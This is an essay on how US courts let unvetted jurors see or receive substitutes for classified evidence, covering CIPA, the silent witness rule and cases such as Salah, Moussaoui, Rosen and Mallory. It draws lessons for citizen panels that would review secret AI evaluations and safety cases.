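# Lay decision-makers and secret evidence: what courts and security review suggest for citizen panels on frontier AI

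## Who the lay decision-makers are and what is kept from them

Courts and governments sometimes ask people who have never worked in security to decide questions that depend on secret material. These people are lay decision-makers, meaning that they decide or advise on a matter without professional expertise in it. Jurors are the most familiar example. A newer one is members of citizen panels, whom a public authority picks by lottery to deliberate on a policy question. Some people now want such panels to review the most advanced AI systems, and much of the evidence about those systems is also secret.

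American federal courts have dealt with secret evidence for decades, and they let jurors see it without a security clearance, which is an official finding, after a background investigation, that a person may be trusted with classified information. If prosecutors put a top secret document into evidence, the law clerk who helps the judge with it and the court reporter who takes down testimony about it both need clearances, but the jurors who decide the case on it do not. These rules come from security procedures that the Chief Justice issued in 2010. Reagan (2013) reprints them in full in *Keeping Government Secrets*, a guide for judges from the research agency of the federal courts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, judges and jurors are exempt from clearance, while defence lawyers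 generally are not.

### Three kinds of secret

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as needing protection for national security. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the American levels by the harm that officials would reasonably expect from a leak. Information is confidential if they expect damage to national security, secret if the damage would be serious, and top secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The classifying official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must use the lower level when there is significant doubt about which one applies.

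The order also limits what officials may classify. The information must fall into one of eight subject categories, among them weapons systems, intelligence methods, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. The government must also own it, control it, or have produced or commissioned it. This second requirement matters for AI because if a company tests its own model and finds that it could help someone build a weapon, the document recording that finding is dangerous but isn't classified unless the government commissioned the test or controls the result.

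A classification marking records an official's judgment, which courts have no authority to overrule, as Reagan notes. The quality of that judgment is disputed. In *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2026, Lauren Harper argues that most classification decisions are subjective and that agencies mark far too much. She cites figures for 2017, the last year with government-wide data, when officials made 58,501 original decisions to classify and 49 million derivative ones, which carry an existing marking over into new material. That is more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one. The ratio suggests caution about treating every marking as a considered finding that letting a juror see the material would do harm, though it doesn't show that the markings were wrong, and Harper is arguing for reform.

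A clearance alone does not give someone access to all classified information. Under the White House order, a person may see classified information only if an agency head or a delegate has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need the specific information to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function". This last condition is called need to know. A panel convened by a federal agency could perhaps meet it, but one convened by an AI company on its own probably could not, however carefully its members were vetted. For especially sensitive intelligence sources and methods, officials further limit access to a small set of people, a practice called compartmentation.

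In an emergency that threatens life, an agency head may make an exception and disclose classified information to people who would otherwise be ineligible, but must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible. Agencies may also waive the need-to-know condition for historical researchers. Neither exception was written for a deliberating public body, but both show that the executive branch can relax its own conditions when it sees a reason to.

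Companies keep proprietary information, such as source code or a manufacturing method, secret for commercial reasons, and no official has to mark it as secret. Contracts protect it, as do court protective orders, which limit who may see evidence and what they may do with it. Nobody needs a government clearance to read a trade secret, but outside a lawsuit a company can usually decline to show it.

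What happens before a grand jury is confidential even when the evidence itself is not sensitive, as when prosecutors present an ordinary bank record. The D.C. Circuit (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, described disclosure as the exception under Rule 6(e) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. The rule lists the people who must keep silent, including the jurors and government attorneys. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Grand Jury Secrecy* gives the traditional reasons: secrecy stops suspects from fleeing or pressuring the jurors, encourages witnesses to speak fully, and protects innocent people from unwarranted prosecution. None of these reasons concerns national security, so grand juries are better evidence about whether lay people can keep quiet than about whether they can safely hold a military secret.

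### Trial juries, grand juries and citizen panels

A trial jury, also called a petit jury, decides the facts of a single case and is then dismissed. In the federal courts it has six to twelve members, according to the U.S. Courts' *Types of Juries*. Jurors decide whether the government has proved a criminal charge beyond reasonable doubt, or whether a civil plaintiff's claim is more likely true than not. They deliberate in private, but the trial is generally public, so a court that is willing to show jurors a secret exhibit must still keep it from the people in the gallery.

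A grand jury decides only whether there is probable cause to believe that someone committed a crime and should stand trial. It has 16 to 23 members, who hear many cases over a term of up to 18 months, or 24 with an extension. It sits in private, so there is no public gallery to keep secret evidence from. But its members hold secrets for much longer than trial jurors do, and they go back to ordinary life between sittings. In a smaller district they may meet only one day every other week.

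Both bodies begin with a random draw. Federal law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*, gives litigants the right to juries "selected at random from a fair cross section of the community" and obliges citizens to serve when summoned. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia, for example, draws names every four years from voter, driving-licence and state identity-card lists to fill a "master wheel", according to its *Public Notice on Process by Which Juror Names are Periodically and Randomly*. It draws again from that wheel to decide who receives a questionnaire, and puts those who qualify on a second wheel, from which it calls people as needed. A trial jury is not a purely random sample, because the judge and lawyers then question the candidates, the judge excuses some on their answers, and the lawyers may strike a certain number without giving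 a reason, as the U.S. Courts' *Juror Selection Process* explains.

Citizen panels are also chosen by lottery, but in two stages, as described by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. A public authority first invites a very large number of people chosen by lot, and some of them volunteer. The organisers then draw the members from the volunteers so that the group broadly resembles the public. These bodies go by various names, and Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes* sorts them into twelve models, including the citizens' assembly and the citizens' jury or panel. A "citizens' jury" in this sense has no connection to a court.

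The members hear from experts and interested groups, deliberate with the help of facilitators, and write recommendations in their own words. On average, a citizens' jury or panel meets for 4.1 days spread over five weeks, according to Chwalisz's figures. Its recommendations are normally advisory, whereas a trial jury's verdict decides the case. Participation is voluntary, so people who dislike the topic or the conditions stay away, and a demand for secrecy or a background check would be one more condition. Members do not have to be citizens in the legal sense. FIDE North America's *Citizens' Assemblies* (2024) uses "citizens" interchangeably with "people", so a panel may include residents whom a federal court could not summon for jury service.

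### What there would be to see in an AI case

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computer systems. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, supported by evidence that will often include evaluations. The argument for showing some of this to randomly chosen citizens draws on the general case for citizen panels. The OECD (2021) holds that representative deliberative groups have proved effective on complex policy problems and in raising public trust, and the OECD's *Deliberative Democracy Toolbox Overview* adds that people more readily trust a process in which they see ordinary people from all parts of society. Developers stand to gain financially if their model is found safe, while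 the public bears part of the risk if that finding is wrong. Whether a model is "safe enough" also depends partly on how much risk people will accept, and engineers have no special authority on that question. FIDE North America counts information among the principles that a citizens' assembly has to meet, and a panel that judged a safety case without any access to the tests behind it would be a poor example of a citizens' assembly.

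A panel is unlikely to ask for a model's weights, because a lay reader learns nothing from a list of numbers and a stolen copy would be the worst possible leak. It would need evaluations and safety cases, which can contain both trade secrets and classified information. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order of June 2026, directs agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. It also directs them to design a voluntary scheme through which developers can give the government early access under confidentiality and intellectual-property terms. A file from that process could contain a company's trade secrets and classified findings on the same page, and permission to see one would not settle whether a panel could see the other.

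### Six answers and three disputes

Governments and courts that want a decision from someone who lacks clearance, or who has no right to a company's secrets, have found six ways to proceed:

1. They give lay people a substitute, such as a summary, a redacted text or an admission of facts, as the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 (CIPA) permits in federal criminal cases.
2. They show lay people the secret itself and trust them with it, as a Maryland federal court did in 1986 when it had secret recordings played through headphones.
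3. They admit people by office, so that a federal judge with life tenure may read the classified information a case requires without any investigation.
4. They vet people first, which is what generally happens to defence lawyers in classified cases.
5. They let specialists look on behalf of others, for instance a cleared lawyer whose client may not see the file, or an expert who answers to the court.
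6. They take the decision away from lay people, as a federal appeals court did in 1977 when it held that the amount of classified material in a suit between Loral and McDonnell Douglas made a jury trial inappropriate.

One trial can combine several of these arrangements. For example, the judge is entitled to read the file as part of the job, the defence lawyer reads it with a security clearance, and the jury gets a summary.

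Which of them would suit a citizen panel depends on three disputed points. One is how often lay people leak secrets. Under the White House order, officials and contractors who disclose classified information risk suspension, dismissal or the loss of their access. A juror has no clearance to lose, and under the Chief Justice's procedures the trial judge is only asked to consider a warning about disclosure. If lay people often leak, it is hard to defend showing them the actual secret material, but if they seldom do, the case for vetting them is much weaker.

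Secrecy may also distort judgment in either direction. A juror might give a document more weight because it is stamped secret, or might distrust a summary because it evidently leaves something out. Preventing lay people from leaking would not address this, and giving them a substitute for the secret document, which is the most secure choice, could make it worse.

The third dispute is about how vetting affects a random sample when investigators remove some of its members. Juries and citizen panels are already imperfect samples, because lawyers strike jurors and most people invited to a panel may never reply. The effect of a clearance process therefore depends on how many more people it would exclude, whether they differ from those who pass, and who does the excluding. For classified information, the executive branch decides whom to exclude. It is also the prosecutor in a criminal trial and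 could well have a stake of its own in a decision about an AI system.

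## Giving jurors substitutes for classified evidence

CIPA's drafters believed that a judge could usually remove the secret from a piece of evidence and still leave the jury what it needs. *Expert Backgrounder*, which explains and defends the Act on the national security law website Just Security, gives the example of an intelligence report that contradicts the prosecution's account of events. If the most sensitive detail in the report is how the agency got the information, the judge can let the jury learn of the contradiction without revealing the source.

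Congress wanted such a procedure because the need to protect secrets was hindering prosecutions. The Senate Judiciary Committee found that in many leak cases the government had to choose between disclosing classified information in court and letting the leaker go unpunished. The choice was harder when the leaked material was more sensitive. Defendants could exploit this by threatening to reveal secrets at trial to get prosecutors to drop the charges, a tactic known as graymail. The committee also saw that an honest defence could create the same risk of disclosure. Reagan mentions a man on trial for hijacking who argued that the hijacking was a CIA operation. A federal court in Florida ruled his classified evidence admissible.

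The Act treats sincere and insincere defendants alike by moving the argument about secret evidence to before the trial. The judge decides what the defence needs, and the government learns which secrets it would have to reveal to prosecute. It can still drop the case if revealing them would be too damaging.

### The procedure from discovery to appeal

The process usually becomes contentious in discovery, when prosecutors hand evidence to the defence. Under section 4, the judge may let prosecutors delete the classified items from a document, or replace the document with a summary or a statement admitting the facts it would tend to prove. Prosecutors may make this request in a written statement that only the judge reads. They must give the defence only what is relevant and helpful to it. The Justice Department's *Synopsis Of Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)*, a guide for federal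 prosecutors, advises them to use this limit first to have the judge exclude as much classified material as possible, and to propose summaries or admissions only for the rest. A defendant may therefore get a summary of one file and never learn that another exists.

Under Section 5, a defendant who expects to reveal classified information, in a document or through a witness's answer, must notify the court and the prosecutors in writing before the trial. The statute requires only a "brief description", but an appeals court held in a leading decision that the notice must specify each secret the defendant believes he needs. If he gives no notice, the judge can bar him from using the information. Defence lawyers often resist giving details because the notice reveals their strategy to prosecutors, but courts have upheld the requirement.

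The judge then holds a hearing under section 6(a) to decide which of these secrets the defence could use at trial. If the Attorney General certifies that an open hearing might reveal classified information, the judge must close it. The judge gives written reasons for each item. Courts differ on how much secrecy should count at this stage. According to Reagan, some apply the ordinary rules of evidence, and one appeals court has held that a trial judge may not consider whether the evidence is classified. Others weigh the public interest in secrecy against the right to a defence.

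For each classified item the judge allows, prosecutors may propose a substitute under section 6(c), either a summary or an admission of facts. In practice, they often offer the original document with the irrelevant secrets blacked out. The judge must accept the proposal if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the secret itself would. The judge does not have to find that jurors would understand the case equally well with either version or reach the same verdict.

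If the judge rejects the substitute, the Attorney General can still block disclosure by filing an affidavit under section 6(e). The court must accept that objection without scrutiny, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* (2016), and must order the defendant to keep the information secret. The judge must then dismiss the indictment unless dismissal would not serve the interests of justice. In that case, the judge chooses a lesser penalty for the government, such as dismissing particular counts, striking a witness's testimony, or ruling against the government on any issue the secret bears on.

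This gives prosecutors a strong reason to write a summary that a judge will accept. A citizen panel could not put similar pressure on an AI company that withheld a test result, unless the rules that set up the panel allowed it to draw a conclusion against the company.

Section 7 lets the government appeal immediately if the judge orders disclosure, penalises the government for refusing to disclose, or denies a protective order. Before trial, the government has fourteen days to appeal. If it appeals during the trial, the judge adjourns, and the appeals court must hear the argument within four days and decide within another four, excluding weekends and holidays. The Solicitor General, who supervises the government's appeals, must approve each one. Section 7 gives defendants no such right, so a defendant who thinks a summary is unfair must normally go through the trial with it and challenge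 it on appeal if convicted.

### Who compares the summary with the original

A judge approves every substitute, and the jury sees only the result. The judge can check a substitute more reliably if the defence has seen the original. In a section 6 hearing, the defence has often seen it, because the defendant is a former official who handled the documents or the defence lawyers hold clearances. The defence can then point out anything the summary leaves out. In discovery under section 4, the judge may have to compare the two versions without help from the defence.

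Judges have partly remedied this by also hearing the defence privately. In the prosecution of Vice President Dick Cheney's chief of staff, the judge accepted secret submissions only if the government explained why even cleared defence lawyers could not see the material, and he let those lawyers tell him what they needed without the prosecutors present. The judge in Donald Trump's criminal case in Washington did much the same. According to the *Opinion and order granting govt motion for CIPA s.4 protective order* (2023), the court reviewed the withheld material, discussed it with the defence in a private hearing, and found that the government's summary covered everything in that material that could be relevant and helpful.

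A summary does not have to match the original in every detail. The Congressional Research Service's 2024 briefing notes that courts have required it to be neutrally worded and not to favour the government. Some judges enforce this. In one espionage case, the trial judge decided that several of the government's redactions would weaken the defence and ordered different ones over the government's objection. The appeals court found no fault with that.

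Appeals courts can check the comparison again, but they work under the same handicap. In 2012 one such court, the Sixth Circuit, described its position as unfamiliar. The defence lawyers could not see the classified record, so the judges had to read it as if they were "standby counsel for the defendants" and look for anything that might help the defence. They could not consult the defendants about what they found. Still, someone independent had read both versions, and the public cannot count on that when an AI company redacts its own safety report.

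### A worked example: the trial of Muhammad Salah

Prosecutors in Chicago accused Muhammad Salah of helping to fund Hamas. Part of their evidence was a confession he gave in Israeli custody in 1993. Salah claimed that his interrogators had obtained it by torture, and he first asked the judge to exclude it. According to *U.S. v. Marzook*, the ruling on that request, the court closed the hearing to the public while two interrogators testified under the names Nadav and Haim. The government waived most of the classification for Salah and his lawyers so that they could attend. The judge heard the small part that remained classified without them. It concerned the interrogators' credibility, and she refused to draw any inference from it in the government's favour, to make up for the defence's absence.

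The interrogators were then due to testify again, before a jury, and Salah wanted to use classified parts of their earlier testimony. The two sides disagreed about what he was entitled to. Prosecutors argued that substitutes need only reflect material that was helpful to the defence. Salah argued that the government had to disclose anything relevant and admissible or else give up the prosecution. As Judge Amy St. Eve (2006), in *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, explained, both were wrong, because section 6(c) itself supplies the test of substantially the same ability to make a defence. She approved five substitutes. In them the government admitted, for the purposes of this trial only, that:

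- in early 1993 the Israel Security Agency authorised its interrogators to use hoods, handcuffs and shackles, to cuff a detainee to a chair between sessions, to threaten him or threaten to arrest his relatives, to withhold his mattress and blankets for up to 48 hours, and, with a supervisor's approval, to slap him if they decided that he was hiding information about an imminent threat to life;
- the agency had housed Salah for about ten days in two prison facilities, each time with ten to twenty prisoners whom it had instructed in how to get information from him, whom it did not record, and who received shorter sentences, better conditions or money for taking part;
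- interrogators trained for several years in subjects that included Arabic, Arabic culture and religion, human psychology, and ways to manoeuvre a person into giving information;
- Israeli soldiers customarily blindfolded detainees on the way to prison;
- the cell in which Salah had once waited for several hours was tall enough to stand in but too small to lie down in, and had a bench.

The judge checked these statements against the classified documents and the testimony she had heard. She refused to add wording that the defence wanted but the classified material did not support. She also removed a passage of her own at Salah's request, and he turned down a sixth substitute she had approved. The admissions bound only the government, which could not contradict them and could not use them if Salah chose not to.

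Salah's claim that interrogators slapped him on the head and face is the clearest example of how he could use the admissions. Jurors learned from the first admission that the agency permitted slapping if a detainee was concealing an imminent threat to life, and an interrogator had already testified that Salah was such a "ticking time bomb." His lawyers could use the two together to argue that the slapping had happened. The admission covered only what the agency allowed, so they had to get evidence about Salah himself from witnesses.

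Salah objected that this violated his constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him, because his lawyers could not question them about the classified facts behind the admissions. St. Eve conceded some tension but answered that the right guarantees an opportunity for effective cross-examination, and that the jury already had the damaging facts in a form that neither the government nor a witness could contradict. The defence then questioned Nadav for almost four full days and used each of the five admissions, some of them several times, in cross-examining the witnesses.

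Salah's lawyers also worried that jurors would wonder why the defense was reading out statements instead of asking questions. So each time they read one, the judge explained to jurors what classified information is, that the admissions stood in for some of it, and that the law prohibited the lawyers from asking questions whose answers would disclose it. Jurors were to decide "what weight, if any, to give to these admissions". Reagan reprints this instruction as a model for other judges. Jurors who hear it learn that some information is being withheld from them, but not how much.

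After the interrogators had testified, the judge concluded that the substitutes had worked. Her judgment carries some weight because she had watched the witnesses and read the originals, but she was assessing her own decision, and months earlier she had found the same interrogators "extremely credible". *Secrets and Lies*, a history of the case published by the Institute for Palestine Studies, takes the opposite view of the confession, treating it as the product of torture, and counts the closing of the courtroom during crucial testimony among the signs of an eroding rule of law. Outsiders cannot tell from the opinion whether the substitutes were fair, because the public version blacks out several passages where the judge describes the classified sources and compares her wording with them.

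### Substitutes for witnesses

A summary of what a witness has already said is a weaker substitute than a summary of a document, because the witness may answer a new question in an unexpected way. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, faced this difficulty in the case of Zacarias Moussaoui, for whom prosecutors sought the death penalty over the attacks of September 11, 2001.

Moussaoui wanted testimony from captured members of al-Qaeda. The trial judge found that one of them knew the plot well and would support Moussaoui's claim that he had no part in it. She ordered that lawyers question the prisoners by video link from an undisclosed location. The government refused and offered substitutes based on reports about the witnesses. The judge rejected the substitutes because she considered the reports' information unreliable and the substitutes poorly drafted. As a penalty for the government's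 refusal, she ruled out the death sentence and barred prosecutors from suggesting that Moussaoui was involved in the attacks or knew of them.

In *United States v. Moussaoui* (Wilkins, 2004), the appeals court upheld part of this. It agreed that the witnesses could help the defence and that the government's substitutes were inadequate. But it held that the trial judge was wrong to conclude that nobody could write adequate ones, so it lifted the penalties and sent the case back for her and the parties to try again under its guidance. CIPA did not strictly apply to these witnesses, but the court borrowed its approach. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the ruling, a substitute is not inadequate just because it differs from live questioning, as every substitute will. It must put the defendant in substantially the position he would have been in without the security concerns.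 Moussaoui later pleaded guilty, which ended the dispute.

One episode in the case shows how much reviewing judges depend on the government for information. The appeals court judges had read the classified file when they issued their first opinion in April 2004. Three weeks later, the government wrote to "clarify certain factual matters" and disclosed that members of the prosecution team had provided information to people whom the public text does not identify. The judges had not known this, and they were concerned that it might have made the witnesses' statements less reliable. They ordered the government to explain why it had told neither court earlier, and then issued an amended opinion.

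Sometimes only the witness's identity is secret. In a prosecution in Texas over charity money that reached Hamas, the trial judge let two Israeli security officers testify under pseudonyms, and an appeals court approved. The defence never learned their real names, but it received more than twenty volumes of the material on which one of them had based his expert opinion, and it could question him about his training and possible bias. This kind of substitution is easier because the jury still hears the evidence and watches the witness answer.

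### Extensions to other kinds of evidence

Two leak prosecutions in 2011 widened the use of substitutes. In one, Thomas Drake, a former employee of the National Security Agency, faced evidence that was unclassified but protected by a separate statute because it concerned the agency's activities. His lawyers argued that CIPA covers only classified information. The court still allowed substitutes, reasoning that judges have their own authority to use them wherever a government privilege applies. The ruling is relevant to AI evaluations because many of them are sensitive but unclassified, although a company could not claim the agency's privilege.

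In the case of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer, prosecutors wanted substitutes for evidence they planned to present themselves. The defence objected that the Act exists to stop graymail, that "the government cannot graymail itself", and that prosecutors who wanted to use a secret should declassify it or do without. The judge permitted limited substitutions and gave her reasons in a sealed hearing. This result is harder to defend by the drafters' reasoning than the one in Salah's case, because a summary of the prosecution's own evidence helps to convict the accused. In Salah's case, the summary contained facts that helped the accused, and he could decline to use it.

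A summary cannot prove some facts. For the main Espionage Act offences, prosecutors must prove to the jury that a document relates to the national defence and that its release could harm the country. Jurors can hardly judge how dangerous a document is from a text that leaves out the dangerous part. Just Security, which is otherwise favourable to the Classified Information Procedures Act, accepts that a summary or an admission is inadequate in most such cases. Prosecutors then look for documents sensitive enough to persuade a jury but not too sensitive to show, or they ask to let jurors read the secret while witnesses refer to it in code. A citizen panel deciding whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon would face a similar difficulty, because the details that make the finding convincing may also be hazardous.

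### What the jury cannot know it is missing

Critics of substitution argue that jurors cannot tell what a summary leaves out, and that the defendant, who has the strongest reason to object, may not have seen the original either. Defenders reply that an independent judge has read both versions and will refuse a summary that hurts the defence.

The reply is convincing when the defendant already knows the secret. A former official on trial for a leak can tell the judge which omitted line matters and why. The reply is weaker in terrorism cases, where the government is more likely to keep the material from the accused as well as from the public. Defense lawyers can explain their theory of the case to the judge in private, but they must guess what the file contains. The judge then has to notice, without their help, that an ordinary-looking date or name disproves the prosecution's timeline. Members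 of Congress have proposed two changes to address this weakness. One would have required the Attorney General personally to invoke the government's privilege before prosecutors could limit a defendant's access. The other would have barred classified evidence from the jury unless the defendant had received it. The Congressional Research Service's 2024 briefing lists both as earlier proposals that lawmakers could take up again.

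A citizen panel would need an independent reader, but that would probably not be enough. A judge comparing a summary with the classified original knows what the prosecution has to prove and how the defendant responds, and can check whether the summary omits anything relevant to either. A panel reviewing a safety case has nobody in the defendant's role unless the organisers appoint someone. Without that person, the reader who approves the summary would have to decide what the panel might have wanted to ask.

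### The Bolton prosecution, 2025–2026

A recent case in Maryland shows how long the procedure takes, though it never reached a jury. Prosecutors charged John Bolton, a former national security adviser to Trump, with 18 counts over diary-like notes he had sent to family members from a personal email account. All Rise News reported that his lawyer told the court it was not a typical Espionage Act case, because the charges concerned Bolton's own diary entries and not documents with classification markings.

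Intelligence agencies had to review the seized material before the defence could see it, according to the broadcaster KRDO. At a hearing in November 2025, both sides proposed to finish handing over evidence in late May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ says more charges against John Bolton could be filed* reports that Judge Theodore Chuang asked why this needed seven months and criticised prosecutors for not settling more with the agencies before bringing charges. He ordered them to move faster, but set the next status conference for October 2026. A citizen panel usually sits for only a few days, so such a review would have to finish before its members first met, and they could not easily ask for another file halfway through.

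Bolton pleaded guilty in June 2026 to one count of retaining national defence information (Diaz, 2026, *John Bolton, former Trump national security adviser, pleads guilty*). No juror therefore saw a summary or an admission in place of classified evidence. The dispute over secrecy moved to his sentencing, scheduled for 4 December, and the government asked to hold parts of it in private. The Daily Beast's *Trump Busted Trying to Punish Insider in Secret* reported that nine news organisations objected, citing a 1986 Fourth Circuit ruling against "blind acceptance" of official claims that secrecy is necessary. On the eve of the hearing, the judge closed portions of it and ordered the government to publish a redacted version of its classified sentencing memorandum (Foretek, 2026, *Bolton Sentencing Stays Open Except For Classified Material*).

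## Showing classified exhibits to jurors who have not been vetted

A summary is least likely to be enough in Espionage Act trials, because jurors have to judge the secret document itself. A classification marking may be evidence that the document contains national defence information, meaning information that the government holds closely and whose release could damage national security. But the marking does not settle the question, as the trial judge T.S. Ellis explained in *United States v. Rosen* (2007), and jurors are free to conclude that an official over-marked a harmless memo.

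The argument for showing jurors the original exhibit is that whoever decides a case should see the evidence behind the decision. It also assumes that unvetted jurors are an acceptable risk, because the judge can instruct them not to disclose what they see and most will obey. Federal courts have accepted both points for decades. Their disputes have mostly been about how to show jurors classified exhibits in a courtroom open to the public.

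### What paragraph 6 permits

Paragraph 6 of the Chief Justice's security procedures exempts jurors from vetting. The Chief Justice issued the procedures on 1 December 2010, and they took effect on 15 January 2011. Under the wording in Reagan's guide, nobody may read them "to require an investigation or security clearance of the members of a jury" or use them to interfere with a jury's functions, which include "access to classified information introduced as evidence". The judge should also consider, at any time during the trial, warning jurors not to disclose what they have seen, whether or not either side asks for the warning.

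CIPA required the Chief Justice to consult the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense on these rules, so the officials most concerned with secrecy had a chance to object to the exemption. The exemption covers only criminal cases in the federal courts, so it gives a citizen panel no right to see classified material. It provides that the procedures do not require background checks on jurors, but it does not forbid a judge to order them. Ellis wrote in 2007 that jurors in classified cases had never needed clearances. His reasons included the time and effort that clearances take and doubt about whether the Constitution lets a court exclude jurors who could not pass.

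The 1981 version of the paragraph told judges to consider a warning only after the verdict and only if the government asked for one. Ellis relied on this timing to object when prosecutors proposed warning jurors as part of their trial plan. He also objected to the warning itself, because jurors who are told to guard some information may infer that it is national defence information, which is what they are there to decide. The 2010 revision removed the objection about timing but not the objection to the warning itself. Experiments could test whether jurors draw this inference from a warning.

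In addition to the warning, the court appoints a security specialist from the Justice Department to serve in a neutral capacity and look after the classified exhibits. When nobody is using the exhibits, they stay in a safe that only cleared staff can open. The specialist returns them to the department after the case and any appeals. They remain classified because CIPA lets a court admit a classified document into evidence without changing its status. Jurors will still remember what they saw, but they take nothing on paper with them if the court has followed its own procedures.

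### How the silent witness rule works

Some courts use the silent witness rule to keep secret exhibits from the people who are usually in the public gallery. Jurors read the exhibit to themselves, and everyone else avoids saying aloud what is in it. The Fourth Circuit seems to have coined the name in 1987, in *United States v. Zettl*. According to the opinion on Justia, an online law library, prosecutors accused Zettl of delivering a Navy document to someone not authorised to receive it, and his co-defendant Edgington of accepting and keeping it.

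The Zettl court described the procedure in a passage that later judges have repeated, among them Niemeyer (2022), in *US v. Kevin Mallory*. It works like this:

1. The judge, the lawyers, the witness and the jurors each have a copy of the classified document.
2. A lawyer asks the witness about it without reading any of the secret parts aloud.
3. The witness answers by referring to specific places in the document, such as a page and line.
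4. The jurors find the place and read it for themselves.

Page references are not enough when a witness has to talk about a particular country or person, so prosecutors have added code names, with a key for everyone who has a copy of the exhibit. Lamb (2008), in *The Muted Rise of the Silent Witness Rule in National Security Litigation*, gives the example of a witness who mentions being at "Airport A", which the jurors' key lists as Baghdad International Airport. Jurors hear recorded conversations in full on headphones, while the courtroom speakers switch to static during the secret parts.

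For example, a contractor might be on trial for selling a memo which reports that a radar station in Iceland cannot detect aircraft flying below 300 metres. In the key, Iceland is Country A and the station is Site B. The prosecutor asks, "Looking at page 3, line 9, did Country A ever publish that figure?" The witness replies, "No. Site B would be of little use if an adversary knew what is in line 9." The jurors can read "300 metres" in their copies, but a reporter in the gallery learns only that a site in an unnamed country has a weakness involving some figure.

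Under the silent witness rule, the jury sees the original exhibit but the public does not. When a judge approves a summary as a CIPA substitute, the jury and the public both see only the summary. The silent witness rule means jurors do not have to wonder what a summary leaves out, but the public cannot follow all of the trial.

Zettl is weak authority for the procedure, although courts often quote it. The defence had not objected to the procedure for most of the documents, and the trial judge had insisted that the most important one be shown in open court. The Fourth Circuit described the rule but, for procedural reasons, never decided whether it was proper.

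### What the public and the defendant may miss

Ronald Pelton's 1986 trial in Maryland, where jurors listened to recordings through headphones, shows how small an exception to open court can be. The public got a redacted transcript of the recordings. According to Ellis, this closed five minutes of a trial that lasted days, solely to protect the identity of a target the government still had under surveillance. The judge held that playing the tapes this way was a form of closing the courtroom and that CIPA did not authorise it. He allowed it on constitutional grounds after reading the full transcripts and a classified affidavit explaining the harm disclosure would do. He added that merely asserting national security would not have been enough.

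In the 2008 Abu Ali case, the Fourth Circuit held that the trial court had acted improperly by showing the jury a small amount of classified information while withholding it from the defendant, Reagan reports. The judges declined to say whether the silent witness rule would have been acceptable if Abu Ali had received the same document as the jurors. Jurors may therefore know more than the public, but a criminal court may not convict someone on evidence shown to the jury and withheld from the defendant. If the government is willing to show a document to the jury but not to the defendant, it has to propose a substitute for both or do without the document.

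A citizen panel could face a version of this problem if its members were allowed to read a classified government test of an AI model but the model's developer was not. The developer would not have a criminal defendant's rights, but it could fairly complain that the panel had judged its model on a test it had no chance to dispute.

### From 36 documents to four minutes of tape

Prosecutors tried to use the rule much more heavily against Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, who had worked for the pro-Israel lobbying group AIPAC. They were charged with conspiring to obtain national defence information from government contacts and pass it to colleagues, journalists and foreign officials. The government wanted to use the rule for nearly all the classified material on both sides, which came to 36 documents and 18 minutes 24 seconds of recorded conversation. The public would have had only partial access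 to the evidence on seven of the nine alleged disclosures.

The proposed codes were also elaborate. The same country would have had different names at different points in the trial, to stop people in the gallery from working out the codes. In Ellis's example, Monaco might be Country A when a witness discussed one disclosure and Country B or C when the witness discussed another.

Ellis refused the plan in the first of two rulings in 2007. He found that it would hide the central part of the case from the public, unfairly restrict the defence and was virtually certain to confuse the jury. The government had also made only a general appeal to national security, with no evidence of the specific harm that disclosing each item would cause. Other judges had been wary too. In Oliver North's prosecution in 1988, the trial judge rejected the rule because the case involved thousands of redacted pages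 and he thought it would hamper cross-examination.

The government came back with a request for one document and 6 minutes 45 seconds of recordings. After eleven days of closed hearings on this and other questions about the classified evidence, Ellis had approved the rule for 4 minutes 6 seconds, out of more than four hours of recorded conversation. In his second *United States v. Rosen* opinion (2007), he set out a test with four parts, all of which the government must establish:

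- there is an overriding reason to close part of the trial;
- the closure is no broader than that reason requires;
- there is no reasonable alternative, such as an ordinary CIPA substitute;
- the defendant can make substantially the same defence as if the evidence came out in public and without codes.

The first three come from Supreme Court decisions on when a judge may close a courtroom to the public. Ellis adapted the fourth from CIPA because coded testimony can hurt a defendant in ways that closing the courtroom does not. He held that courts created the rule themselves and that CIPA neither provides for nor prohibits it.

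This ruling came before trial, so it shows what one judge would allow, not how jurors coped. Both Rosen rulings date from 2007, when judges could already look back on Pelton, Zettl and North, although *A Primer on the Silent Witness Rule and United States v Trump* (Parloff, 2023), on Lawfare, places them in 1987.

### Mallory and the public documents

A federal appeals court first approved this practice in 2022, in the case of Kevin Mallory, a former intelligence officer. Mallory had used a phone supplied by a Chinese agent to send the agent a one-page "White Paper" on a proposed American intelligence operation. He argued in part that the paper contained no national defence information because the method of collecting intelligence it described was already public.

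Ellis also presided over this trial, and he let prosecutors use the silent witness rule for nine classified documents and for classified passages in Mallory's messages to the agent. Late in the trial, Mallory's lawyer wanted a government expert to read aloud from public documents that mentioned the same method. Prosecutors objected that reporters in the courtroom would compare those passages with the earlier testimony and work out what the classified papers said. Ellis agreed and made the defence use the rule for its own public exhibits. Jurors read the exhibits in binders while the lawyer asked questions that did not reveal their contents. The lawyer later did the same with the defence's expert.

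In all, this affected 17 public documents and about 25 pages of the transcript, which the appeals court estimated at half an hour of a nine-day trial. Parloff says the trial spent only that half hour under the rule, but in the opinion Niemeyer counted only the defence's questions about public documents, not the time prosecutors spent on the classified ones.

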